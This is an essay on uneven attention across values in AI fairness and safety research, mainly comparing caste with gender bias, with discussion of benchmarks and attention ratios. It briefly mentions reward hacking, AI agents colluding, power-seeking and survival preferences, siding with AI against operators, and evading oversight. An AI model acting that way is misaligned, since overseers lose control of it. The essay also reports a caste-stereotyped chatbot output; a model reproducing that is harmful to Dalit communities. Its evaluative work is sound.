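# Why some human values get far less attention than others in AI safety and fairness research

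## Values, harms and the two research communities

AI systems now screen job applicants, answer medical questions and write software, and they can harm people in the process. Two research fields try to find and prevent this harm. Fairness research covers unequal or demeaning treatment of groups, as well as accountability and transparency. Safety research tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Both fields give some human values more attention than others.

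Research on AI bias has paid far more attention to gender than to caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in South Asia, though caste remains a basis for discrimination. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) collected 189 papers on bias from ten years of publications. Of these, 151 deal with gender and 36 with religion, while caste appears only among their examples of unusual topics, with two papers. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, also describe the literature as concentrated on identities prominent in the Global North, such as race and gender.

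Caste may nevertheless be where current models do worst. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for stereotypes that appear when a question hints at someone's group without naming it. Of the six characteristics tested, caste produced the strongest stereotyping and gender the weakest. No earlier test of this kind had included caste. Why do some harms attract so much more research than others? And are values that nobody measures lost when companies train their systems?

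### Basic terms

A value is something people think is worth having or protecting, such as privacy, piety or community. A harm is a setback that an AI system causes, or helps to cause, to a person, a group or another being. Ghosh and Wilson use a common distinction between allocative and representational harms. An allocative harm withholds an opportunity from people because of who they are, as when a hiring program marks down women's applications. A representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group. For example, *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), an advocacy commentary from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete the sentence "The sewage cleaner is", it often answered "Dalit", the name of a historically oppressed caste group.

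To find out whether the hiring program treats women worse, a researcher has to know which applicants are women. The dataset variable that records this, here a column for sex, is called a sensitive attribute. Large datasets with gender labels already exist, and some researchers in Ghosh and Wilson's sample gave that as their reason for studying gender. Datasets rarely have a column for caste, but models infer it from surnames, places, schools and occupations.

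Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. A chatbot that explains how a medicine works but refuses to help someone poison a relative with it is aligned in that respect. Developers work toward this partly with preference data, which record which of two AI answers a rater preferred. If a rater prefers an answer that points out a flaw in a user's business plan to one that flatters the plan, training nudges the model toward candor. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying People to Study AI* that this procedure uses people as a training signal but does not study them. A value that never changes a rater's choice does not show up in the data.

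A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many bias researchers use BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which has about 58,000 items. In one item, the narrator sees an old man talking to a much younger man in a park, and the model has to say which of them has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that picks the old man has relied on a stereotype.

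### How a value becomes a number

Researchers can't measure fairness or dignity in a machine directly, so they have to turn the idea into a procedure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this process using a scheme from the social sciences. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The researcher starts with a broad idea that covers every possible group and every sense of "demeaning". The researcher then narrows it to an explicit definition by choosing groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and signs to look for, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. The next step is to build an instrument, which consists of instructions for human annotators who count those sentences and a rule for adding up the counts. Applying the instrument to a sample of a system's output gives a score, which developers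 can use to choose between versions of a model or to train the next one.

This narrowing determines which harms are counted. The list of groups in this example omits Dalits, so a system could insult them repeatedly without changing its score. Wallach and colleagues want the definition written out separately so that people outside machine learning, including members of the affected groups, can debate it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed that machine-learning researchers appear to go straight from the broad idea to the test. Researchers who do this still choose which groups to include, but the choice is implicit in the test items. Companies make such choices too. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a language model grade whether outputs were unsafe under OpenAI's own policy, so that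 policy is the working definition of safety for that score.

*ImplicitBBQ* shows the last steps in detail. Vedula and colleagues took BBQ questions, removed the group labels and substituted hints: "Person A has wrinkles", or "Person B prays namaz". They took the caste questions from BharatBBQ, an Indian extension of the benchmark. For questions where "unknown" is the right answer, the score is

bias = (1 − u) × (2s − 1),

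where u is the share of "unknown" answers and s is the share of the remaining answers that match the stereotype. If a model answers "unknown" 40% of the time, and three quarters of its other answers follow the stereotype, it scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Zero means no lean either way, and 1 means the stereotype every time.

Across the eight open-weight models, the average score for caste was 0.60. A model that always guessed, and followed the stereotype four times out of five, would get the same score. The averages for the other categories were 0.43 for socioeconomic status, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Gender had the lowest average, although three models scored above 0.3 on it. When Vedula and colleagues added safety instructions and five worked examples before the questions, the gender score fell to 0.01, but the caste score fell only to 0.23.

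The experiment shows that a model can look nearly free of bias on the well-studied characteristic and still show a good deal of it on one that earlier tests left out. It only loosely supports the broader claim that models improved where researchers looked and stayed bad where they did not, since religion also scores low and has had far less study than gender. The caste hints also rest on the judgment of only ten annotators in India, and the three commercial models in the test, which did better on caste, were their makers' small, cheap ones.

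In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call benchmarks the main scaffolding of progress in AI research. They warn that the features that make benchmarks convenient (standardization, simplicity and portability) often make them poor proxies for real-world effects.

### Fairness research and safety research

Most people who do this work belong to one of two communities with separate histories. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a machine far more capable than people might escape human control. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into technical questions, such as whether a system rewarded for finishing a job will find a way to collect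 the reward without doing the job, and whether people can supervise a system on tasks they cannot check themselves. The field has had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to the long-term future. Safety researchers publish at large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, and often in preprints and blog posts.

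Fairness research, which many authors call AI ethics (a slightly wider label), grew out of older work on technology and society. According to Bo and colleagues, it gained momentum when deployed AI systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Researchers in the field typically ask about a particular system and the people subject to it, such as whether a screening program rejects one group more often than another, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whether the people it rejects can appeal. Since 2018 the field has had two main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people treat value alignment as a third camp, while others place it within one of the two communities.

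Critics on the fairness side say that safety research draws money, talent and attention toward disasters that may never happen, while existing systems already harm people, many of them from marginalized groups. Safety researchers reply that losing control of a very capable system could be an irreversible catastrophe, so work to prevent it has to start before there is evidence that it will happen. Some critics of fairness research also object on engineering grounds that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

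### Measuring the distance between them

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the safety and ethics communities are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and compiled by hand 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "disparate impact". About 11,800 papers matched at least one term. A language model then read each title and abstract and removed the papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442. Roytburg and Miller scored each remaining paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the number of terms it matched from both lists. They classed papers that scored 1 as purely safety (44.6%), papers that scored 0 as purely ethics (45.9%), and the rest as mixed (9.5%).

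For the co-authorship network, they took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations are between researchers in the same community. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two communities is counted once for each community but only once in the total.

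Part of that 83.1% comes from the method, which labels authors using the same papers that link them. Two people who write a safety paper together therefore both move toward the safety label. If the labels are applied strictly, someone with only safety papers and someone with only ethics papers could never share a paper, because it would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Every link across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, and 51% of the authors in the network have one. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, and the real network was far more divided. But shuffling also breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers, so the comparison cannot remove this effect.

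Another of their measurements suggests a milder divide. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each community. With random labels, the cross-community figure would be 21.5%, so there is some separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this closely, so ethics researchers are slightly harder to connect to one another than to safety researchers.

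Keyword labels also introduce errors. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled by hand, the keywords caught about 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model was meant to remove the false matches, but it could not recover papers the keywords had missed, and the keywords still decided which side a paper fell on. "Explainability" and "testing" are safety terms on these lists and "transparency" is an ethics term, so two papers on the same opaque model can fall on opposite sides because of their vocabulary. The published ethics list includes "gender bias", "racial bias", "sexism" and "racism", but no term for religion or caste. A paper on caste is included only if it also uses a general word such as "stereotyping", so a count of what the field studies can reflect which topics the field usually names.

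### What falls between the two

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. They had a language model score how far each paper took up the other field's positions or combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% of the papers did neither to any real degree. They call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, but the scores cannot show intent. Someone writing about a fairness metric, for example, may have had no reason to mention runaway agents. They also found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

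The division matters because a value can be studied extensively in one field and hardly at all in the other, so someone who reads only one literature will get a lopsided idea of what can go wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that concerns about people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, or about companies collecting data without consent, appear almost entirely in the ethics papers. The safety papers account for nearly all the discussion of collusion between AI agents and of models whose stated reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. The two fields overlap most directly in work on value alignment, where a few papers apply safety researchers' training methods to the question of whose values a system should follow.

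Other problems involve both fields, and each can treat them as the other's responsibility. Some filters against toxic language have made models more biased against marginalized groups, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for systematic study of how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other. Caste may be a similar case. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to name "the person doing manual scavenging", the clearing of human waste by hand, which India outlawed decades ago. All three supplied a name without comment, and Grok gave a surname historically tied to communities forced into that work. The audit was small, but it raises a standard safety question about what a model should refuse or flag, as well as a fairness question about which surname it uses.

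AI systems that are each safe alone can still collude, or fail together because they share components. Safety researchers have written about collusion and ethics researchers about shared components, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that engage seriously with both fields and discuss groups of AI systems.

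## When little attention amounts to neglect

Bias researchers give caste little attention, but that alone does not make it neglected. Fairness researchers also rarely study left-handed people, and few would object. A harm or value is neglected when attention to it falls below a stated standard, or baseline, and nobody has a good reason for the shortfall. A blind spot is a neglected harm or value whose absence a field's own methods do not reveal. A benchmark with no questions about caste can create a blind spot, because its scores do not show that caste is missing.

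A researcher can show that a topic gets little attention by counting alone. Neglect is harder to show because the researcher also needs a baseline for comparison and has to check whether something justifies the low attention.

### The attention ratio

One simple measure compares the attention a problem gets with the attention it would get under a baseline:

attention ratio = share of research attention ÷ share under the baseline

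A ratio of 1 means attention is proportional to the baseline, and a ratio of 0.1 means the problem gets a tenth of its proportional share.

Health research offers a worked example. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, compare research money with the burden of disease. They measure burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability. Malaria, pneumonia, diarrhea and tuberculosis together cause 21% of the global burden and receive 0.31% of the money, so their ratio is about 0.015. The dollar and DALY figures that Reiss and Kitcher give for 2001 yield these ratios for single conditions:

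| Condition | Share of disease burden | Share of research money | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 3.2% | 0.27% | 0.09 |
| Tuberculosis | 2.4% | 0.36% | 0.15 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10.1% | 8.9% | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.4 |

These numbers are not fully consistent. In the table, malaria and tuberculosis alone get 0.63% of the money, twice what Reiss and Kitcher cite for four diseases that include those two. The figures come from different reports by the same organization. A twofold error matters little for a ratio of 0.015, since 0.03 is still tiny, but it would matter a great deal for a ratio of 0.7.

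Shares of AI research are harder to measure than shares of money. A paper can cover both gender and religion, so topic shares can add up to more than 100% and need rescaling before they are compared with a baseline. Choosing the baseline is the bigger difficulty. Suppose religion gets 10% of a field's attention, but accounts for 5% of reported incidents and 20% of public concern. It looks overstudied relative to incidents (a ratio of 2) and neglected relative to public concern (a ratio of 0.5).

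### Choosing a baseline

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. They prefer to talk about values, because values always belong to someone and researchers then have to specify which values they mean and whose. Anyone who picks a baseline for judging neglect must do the same.

The natural way to measure harms is by how many people they hurt and how badly. But AI research has no equivalent of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, 14 of which give a principled justification for the levels. Most of the 210 report only how often a model passes or fails, so a mild insult and a serious threat can count the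 same.

Some people fill this gap with their own estimates. *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?*, a forum post, rates more than 30 risks. Its published scores fit the rule

score = probability × severity × (10 − existing coverage).

Gradual loss of human control over decisions scores 0.6 × 50 × (10 − 7) = 90. AI news filters that create echo chambers score 0.75 × 30 × (10 − 0) = 225, with a coverage rating of 0 because the post lists no existing test for them. On these numbers, the news filters are by far the more urgent gap, though the two risks would have tied if the filters' coverage rating had been 6.

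Better data would not settle every question about neglect. In *On the unfairness of the "fair-share principle" for health research*, Wang (2025) points out that back and neck pain cause 3.37% of the global disease burden, while malaria and tuberculosis together cause 3.8%. Judged by total burden, the two pairs deserve almost the same amount of research, although a typical case of malaria is far worse for the patient than a typical case of back pain. The burden statistics also assign each death to one cause, so someone who dies with both HIV and tuberculosis counts only under HIV. Cystic fibrosis, like most rare diseases, falls into a residual category. Anyone counting the burden of AI harms would face similar choices, such as whether to record the harm to a Dalit woman rejected by a hiring program under caste or gender.

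Reported incidents are easier to count, but a harm enters the record only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system and has somewhere to report it. Job applicants, for example, rarely find out how a program treated other applicants. People are also quicker to recognize a harm that researchers have already publicized, so incident counts partly reflect the distribution of attention they are used to judge. The counts also leave out disasters that have not happened yet, which are a large part of what worries safety researchers.

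Surveys of the public's priorities have democratic appeal, but people cannot rank a harm they have never heard of, and a majority may care little about what happens to a small minority. By Reiss and Kitcher's more demanding standard, a society should want the research that people would endorse in a democratic deliberation if they were well informed and took one another's needs seriously. Nobody has held that deliberation about AI, so we can only guess its outcome.

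Laws can serve as a baseline for how much attention a value should get, but different laws cover different concerns. Anti-discrimination laws name characteristics such as sex and religion, but the list varies by country, and a group too weak to win legal protection may be the one that most needs research. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice spells out these duties and names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission, notes that the Code puts more emphasis on misuse than most earlier safety research did, and less on problems such as bias. Someone who takes the Code as a baseline could therefore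 conclude that bias gets too much attention.

Psychologists have drawn up several lists of values. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed, traces moral judgments to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A researcher can check a field against these lists and notice, for example, that it has nothing on tradition or sanctity.

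Lists of values are less useful as baselines for measuring neglect, because they don't specify how much weight each value deserves. If all entries count equally, fairness has a baseline share of 20% in moral foundations theory but less than 10% in Schwartz's scheme, where it is only part of universalism. A field that gave fairness 15% of its attention would be giving it too little by the first list and too much by the second. Neither list has an entry for privacy.

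All these baselines also start from people who are alive now. DALYs measure human life and health. Animals and future people cannot report incidents or answer surveys, and anti-discrimination law does not protect either group. The psychologists' lists describe what humans care about, so a pig's suffering counts only to the extent that humans care about it. Researchers who want to include animals or future people have to add them deliberately and decide how much they count.

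No baseline is good enough to use alone. But the baselines have different flaws, so the case that a harm is neglected is much stronger when it scores far below 1 on several of them than when it does so only on a single, favorable one.

### The case for uneven attention

A defender of current research could reply that a sensible field would spread its attention unevenly. The argument goes like this:

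1. Researchers have limited time and money, and should use them where they do the most good.
2. Some problems are more severe than others.
3. Some problems are more tractable, meaning that research is more likely to make progress on them.
4. Other fields already deal with some of the problems.
5. So the best distribution is uneven, and a low attention ratio does not prove neglect.

Reiss and Kitcher accept part of this. Under their "fair-share principle", research money should be proportional to the suffering a disease causes, at least where diseases are about equally tractable. This amounts to a target ratio of 1, with disease burden as the baseline. Wang objects that even this is too rigid, and would allow departures to help the worst-off patients or to account for tractability and cost.

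Some uneven distribution of attention would be best, but critics object to the particular distribution that exists. Anyone defending it has to show that the favored problems are more severe, more tractable or less well covered elsewhere.

In health research, funding plainly does not follow severity. In AI research, hardly anyone has checked whether attention does, and the little evidence available does not support the current pattern. Caste gets very little study, yet it scored worst in Vedula and colleagues' tests. This is only a hint, because a high bias score is not the same as a severe harm. Safety researchers can make a stronger appeal to severity, because an irreversible catastrophe might outweigh many smaller harms even if it is unlikely. That could justify studying catastrophes more than bias, but it doesn't explain why gender has about 75 times as many papers as caste in Ghosh and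 Wilson's sample.

Tractability is a better excuse, since labeled datasets do make gender easier to study than caste. But people have to create those datasets, so a topic can be tractable partly because earlier researchers gave it attention. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar problem in a dispute over industrial chlorine around the Great Lakes. Regulators assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted those they could prove harmful. They could never finish, because there were tens of thousands of these chemicals, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Critics, including Greenpeace, wanted to presume the whole class dangerous so that regulators wouldn't have to test every chemical. Industry had also spent about a century developing chlorine products, so there were fewer alternatives than there might have been.

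Whether a study looks impossible can thus depend on the method people insist on using. A study of caste bias will seldom begin if it needs a dataset with a caste column. Vedula and colleagues got a first measurement without one by hinting at caste in their questions.

Research can be tractable but expensive. Wang cites cancer research that uses radioactive drugs, where scientists know what to try next but the raw materials cost a lot. Researchers who call a topic intractable may only mean that it is expensive. That could still be a good reason not to study it, but they should say what the research would cost and what it might achieve.

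Health research also offers a convincing example of the fourth premise. Proportional funding would give road injuries 2–3% of the health research budget. Wang argues that safer roads, lower speed limits and seat-belt rules are a better response, and that a transport department can pay for them. Health researchers who leave road injuries alone are therefore not neglecting them.

This excuse works only if the other field does the research and its results reach the people who need them. Yu and colleagues found that only five of 210 benchmarks test for hazards that other researchers had documented but safety evaluation mostly ignores. One such hazard is that models perform worse on data unlike their training data. A developer who relies on standard safety benchmarks gets little benefit from knowledge that stays in another field's literature.

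It also matters whose work is under review. Wang says it would be odd to criticize a breast cancer charity for failing to match the national burden of disease. Similarly, a small research group can specialize in gender bias without neglecting anything. A charge of neglect makes more sense against a whole field, or against a funder with a duty to the general public.

Finally, an explanation is not always an excuse. Reiss and Kitcher explain why drug companies ignore diseases of the poor with a rough formula. Developing a drug costs about $800 million, so companies lose interest if

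N × x < 800,000,000,

where N is the number of sufferers and x is what each can pay per year. Ten million people who can each pay $10 offer only $100 million. This accounts very well for the lack of research on their disease, but gives no reason to think that the research would do little good.

Wang concludes that proportional shares are not an ideal to aim for, and it does seem a mistake to push every AI harm toward a ratio of 1. The ratio is still useful for deciding where to ask questions. The baselines are so rough that a ratio of 0.9 needs no explanation, but a ratio of 0.01 does. If the only explanation available is that the topic was unprofitable or had no dataset, it is fair to call so little attention neglect.

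### Undone science and blind spots

People outside research can also judge whether there is a good enough reason for giving a topic little attention. Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civic groups consider valuable to the public, but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They attribute this to elites, who set the agendas of both public and private funders. Because research is expensive, it tends to reflect the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They stress that this is only a tendency, since elites disagree with one another, funders differ, and some projects need no outside money.

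A movement sees an open question that deserves an answer, while researchers may regard the same question as dangerous or not worth pursuing. Caste bias in chatbots has some features of undone science, since an advocacy organization, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, ran its own audit. But looking for neglect in the complaints of organized groups will miss people who have no movement. It can also miss animals and future people, who depend entirely on others to speak for them.

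Blind spots are harder still, because there may be no complaint at all. Frickel and colleagues borrow the word "nescience" for ignorance that people are unaware of, which makes surprises possible. Safety benchmarks rarely look for such surprises. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests for known, predefined risks. Another 33 look for new examples of risks researchers already expect, for instance by automatically varying the prompts that break a model's safeguards. Only two look for failures that nobody anticipated. One uses language models to write new tests, and the other lets several models interact, which can bring out behavior such as herding.

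A plain statement of what a benchmark leaves out would help readers notice the omission. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with one.

### A gap partly made by the sample

Counting what a field tests can show what it overlooks, but the count has limits. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how well widely used benchmarks cover the concerns of the EU's Code of Practice. They took 22 categories from the Code, of which 13 are capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine are propensities, or behavioral tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. They read the public documentation of five large AI developers to see which benchmarks the companies used, and settled on six with 194,955 questions in total.

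Prandi and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign each question to the categories that the question tests. They first compared the model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In an average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or present falsehoods as fact. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between them. The first three are central to loss of control, and Prandi and colleagues concluded that there is no standardized method for detecting when those capabilities emerge.

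That conclusion goes well beyond the sample. About 59% of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and another 30% come from the bias benchmark BBQ. A chemistry exam can't show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Prandi and colleagues left out tests that bear more directly on dangerous capabilities. They list SecureBio among the tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but it is not in the final six, and this may help explain why they found only 17 questions on CBRN capabilities. They dropped coding benchmarks as having little relevance to safety, although writing code is a large part of AI research. Specialized evaluations by outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research are missing too.

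Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only six benchmarks. They reply that they wanted to examine the evidence developers commonly disclose, and that confidential tests are no substitute for public accountability. This is a reasonable defense of the narrower claim that the general benchmarks companies often cited in 2025 provided almost no evidence about loss of control. It doesn't show that researchers had neglected the subject. In the same year, Vanschoren described work on loss of control as at an early stage, but cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. He also cited a survey of 144 safety datasets, some of which test for power-seeking.

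The choice of benchmarks can determine whether a value looks overstudied or neglected. Suppose each of the 22 categories deserves an equal share of the questions, or 4.5%. Bias accounts for 28.6%, so its attention ratio is 6.3 and it looks heavily overstudied. But nearly all of the bias questions come from one benchmark, BBQ. Without BBQ, bias makes up 1.2% of the remaining questions and its ratio drops to 0.26.

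High coverage figures need the same care. Prandi and colleagues report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, mostly because they include questions about hallucination and bias. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU items, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, but getting a history date wrong is little evidence of whether a model can manipulate voters. They also add up the totals for five categories, so a question that falls into two of them counts twice.

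### The 2026 systemic-risk index

A more recent mapping starts from dedicated safety tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., September 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which grades 18 models on the Code's four systemic risks. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which do not include MMLU or BBQ. Among the items are requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime tasks, and attempts to get the model to persuade people in pursuit of unethical goals. Emmerson and colleagues also reword the items and embed them in simulated workplaces, so that a model gains less from having memorized a public test.

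The index fills some of the gaps in the earlier corpus, but its coverage is still uneven. Eleven sets of results count toward the grade for harmful manipulation, three toward cyberattacks and two toward CBRN weapons. The grade for loss of control depends on a single benchmark, Advanced AI Risk, made up of forced-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival, and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. The answers show what a model says it would choose, but not whether it can evade oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research, the capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions.

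This one benchmark still has a large influence, because the published overall scores equal the plain average of the four risk scores. Advanced AI Risk therefore makes up a quarter of a company's grade, as much as all eleven manipulation results together. Giving the four risks equal weight is also a choice of baseline.

The list under manipulation is probably long partly because of EuroSafeAI's earlier work. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) describes a certificate that graded models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and the avoidance of socially harmful actions. Several of the manipulation tests follow the same themes. One compares how favorably a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders, and another asks it to respond to statements from a mid-century scale of authoritarian personality. These tests are useful, but a model could do badly on them without being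 good at manipulating people. Discrimination has no heading of its own because it is not one of the Code's four systemic risks.

Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven, and they let users trace each grade to the benchmarks behind it. Of the 21 people they surveyed who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

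## Which groups fairness research studies

Several teams have counted which groups bias researchers study, and gender comes first in every count. The newest count is Ghosh and Wilson's, and its reliability depends on how they selected the papers.

### How the 189 papers were chosen

Ghosh and Wilson searched for papers from 2014 onward in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language technology, and at the FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI conferences. Their keywords matched the titles or abstracts of 208 papers in the Anthology and 19 at FAccT. They searched NeurIPS and AAAI through Google Scholar, which returned 3,980 and 3,350 results, and took only the first 250 from each. That left 727 abstracts to read. They kept papers on bias tied to human identity and dropped those on other biases, such as a model's tendency to favor whichever answer comes first. After two rounds, 189 papers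 remained.

The cut to 250 discarded about 93% of the results from NeurIPS and AAAI. Most of these were probably irrelevant, but Google's ranking determined which results Ghosh and Wilson saw. It tends to favor papers with many citations, and papers on a popular topic like gender collect citations more easily, so the cut may have inflated gender's share. The keywords also missed some relevant work. Ghosh and Wilson mention a study of image generators in South Asia that was excluded because its title didn't contain "bias", "harm" or "stereotype".

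The field is also much larger than 189 papers. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) began with 14,355 different papers that had "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, though many were off topic.

### Gender against religion

In Ghosh and Wilson's sample of 189 papers, 79.9% study gender, 30.2% race or ethnicity, 20.6% age, 19.1% religion and 13.2% nationality. The shares add up to 163% because many papers cover more than one category.

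After rescaling, gender has 151 of the 308 entries, or 49%, and religion has 36, or 11.7%. If each of the five categories deserves an equal share, the baseline is 20%:

gender: 49 ÷ 20 ≈ 2.5

religion: 11.7 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.58

Gender's ratio is about 4.2 times religion's (151 divided by 36). The individual ratios are less stable because they depend on which categories are on the list. If caste is added as a sixth category, with its two papers (one of them by Ghosh), its ratio is 0.04, and religion's rises to 0.70 even though the number of papers on religion hasn't changed.

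Researchers in this sample wrote about gender roughly four times as often as about religion. That alone does not show that religion is neglected, and its low bias score in Vedula and colleagues' tests is evidence against that, at least for the models they tested. The case that caste is neglected is stronger, based on both how often researchers wrote about it and its bias score.

### Older counts

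Three earlier surveys cover different parts of the field. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) reviews 273 papers released before 2024. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 100 papers on running software to check whether it treats people unfairly. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) covers 164 papers up to early 2022, but its figures below are for software-engineering venues only. A dash means the survey lists no figure.

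| Papers that study | Ghosh and Wilson | Gupta and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Soremekun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 114 | 89 | 24 |
| Race | 57 (with ethnicity) | 36 (ethnicity: 24) | 57 | 21 |
| Age | 39 | 9 | 41 | 15 |
| Nationality or country | 25 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| Religion | 36 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Sexual orientation | – | 12 | 2 | – |
| Disability | – | 11 | 2 | – |
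| Class or social status | – | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The two surveys nearly agree on gender, with Gupta and colleagues putting it at 48% and Ghosh and Wilson's rescaled figure at 49%. Ghosh and Wilson's 79.9% isn't comparable with the 48%, because Gupta and colleagues' percentages are shares of the 239 entries in their table, not of the 273 papers.

The two reviews disagree much more about age and religion. Ghosh and Wilson found 39 papers on age in a sample of 189, while Gupta and colleagues found nine in a larger sample and don't list religion at all. One likely reason is that Ghosh and Wilson recorded every attribute a paper covers, about 1.6 per paper, whereas Gupta and colleagues have fewer entries than papers. If so, many of the papers on age and religion in Ghosh and Wilson's count are probably about several attributes at once, and few may be about religion in particular.

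Gender appears 12 times as often as religion in the software-engineering count and about 30 times as often in the survey of fairness testing. Much of that work uses tables of census, credit or court records, so the attributes it covers depend heavily on those tables' columns. The order at the top (gender, then race) is therefore solid, but the size of gender's lead over religion varies widely with the kind of research. All three older surveys also describe a field that had barely begun to study chatbots.

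### Papers that name nobody

A paper can be about fairness without discussing any particular group. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 526 papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences from 2018 to 2021. They found that 40% mentioned no effect of AI systems on any person or group, and another 31% mentioned unequal effects only weakly, perhaps in passing. The share that mentioned no effect fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021.

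Even the papers that discussed unequal effects often didn't name the people affected. No affected group was named in 62% of the papers with a weak mention of unequal effects, 24% of those with a substantial discussion and 11% of those that made them their main subject. These figures imply that at most about 35% of the 526 papers named an affected group. Race and gender were by far the most common.

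Some of the other papers had no need to name anyone, since a philosophical paper about responsibility may apply to everybody. But Birhane and colleagues also object that papers can treat a group superficially even when they name it. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. After the news organization ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, researchers began using the data to test fairness methods. Birhane and colleagues say that many of them adjusted the predictions without asking how policing had shaped the arrest records. Such a paper still counts toward the total for race, and 26 of the 100 papers in Chen and colleagues' survey use the prediction of crime or reoffending as a task.

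### What a category hides

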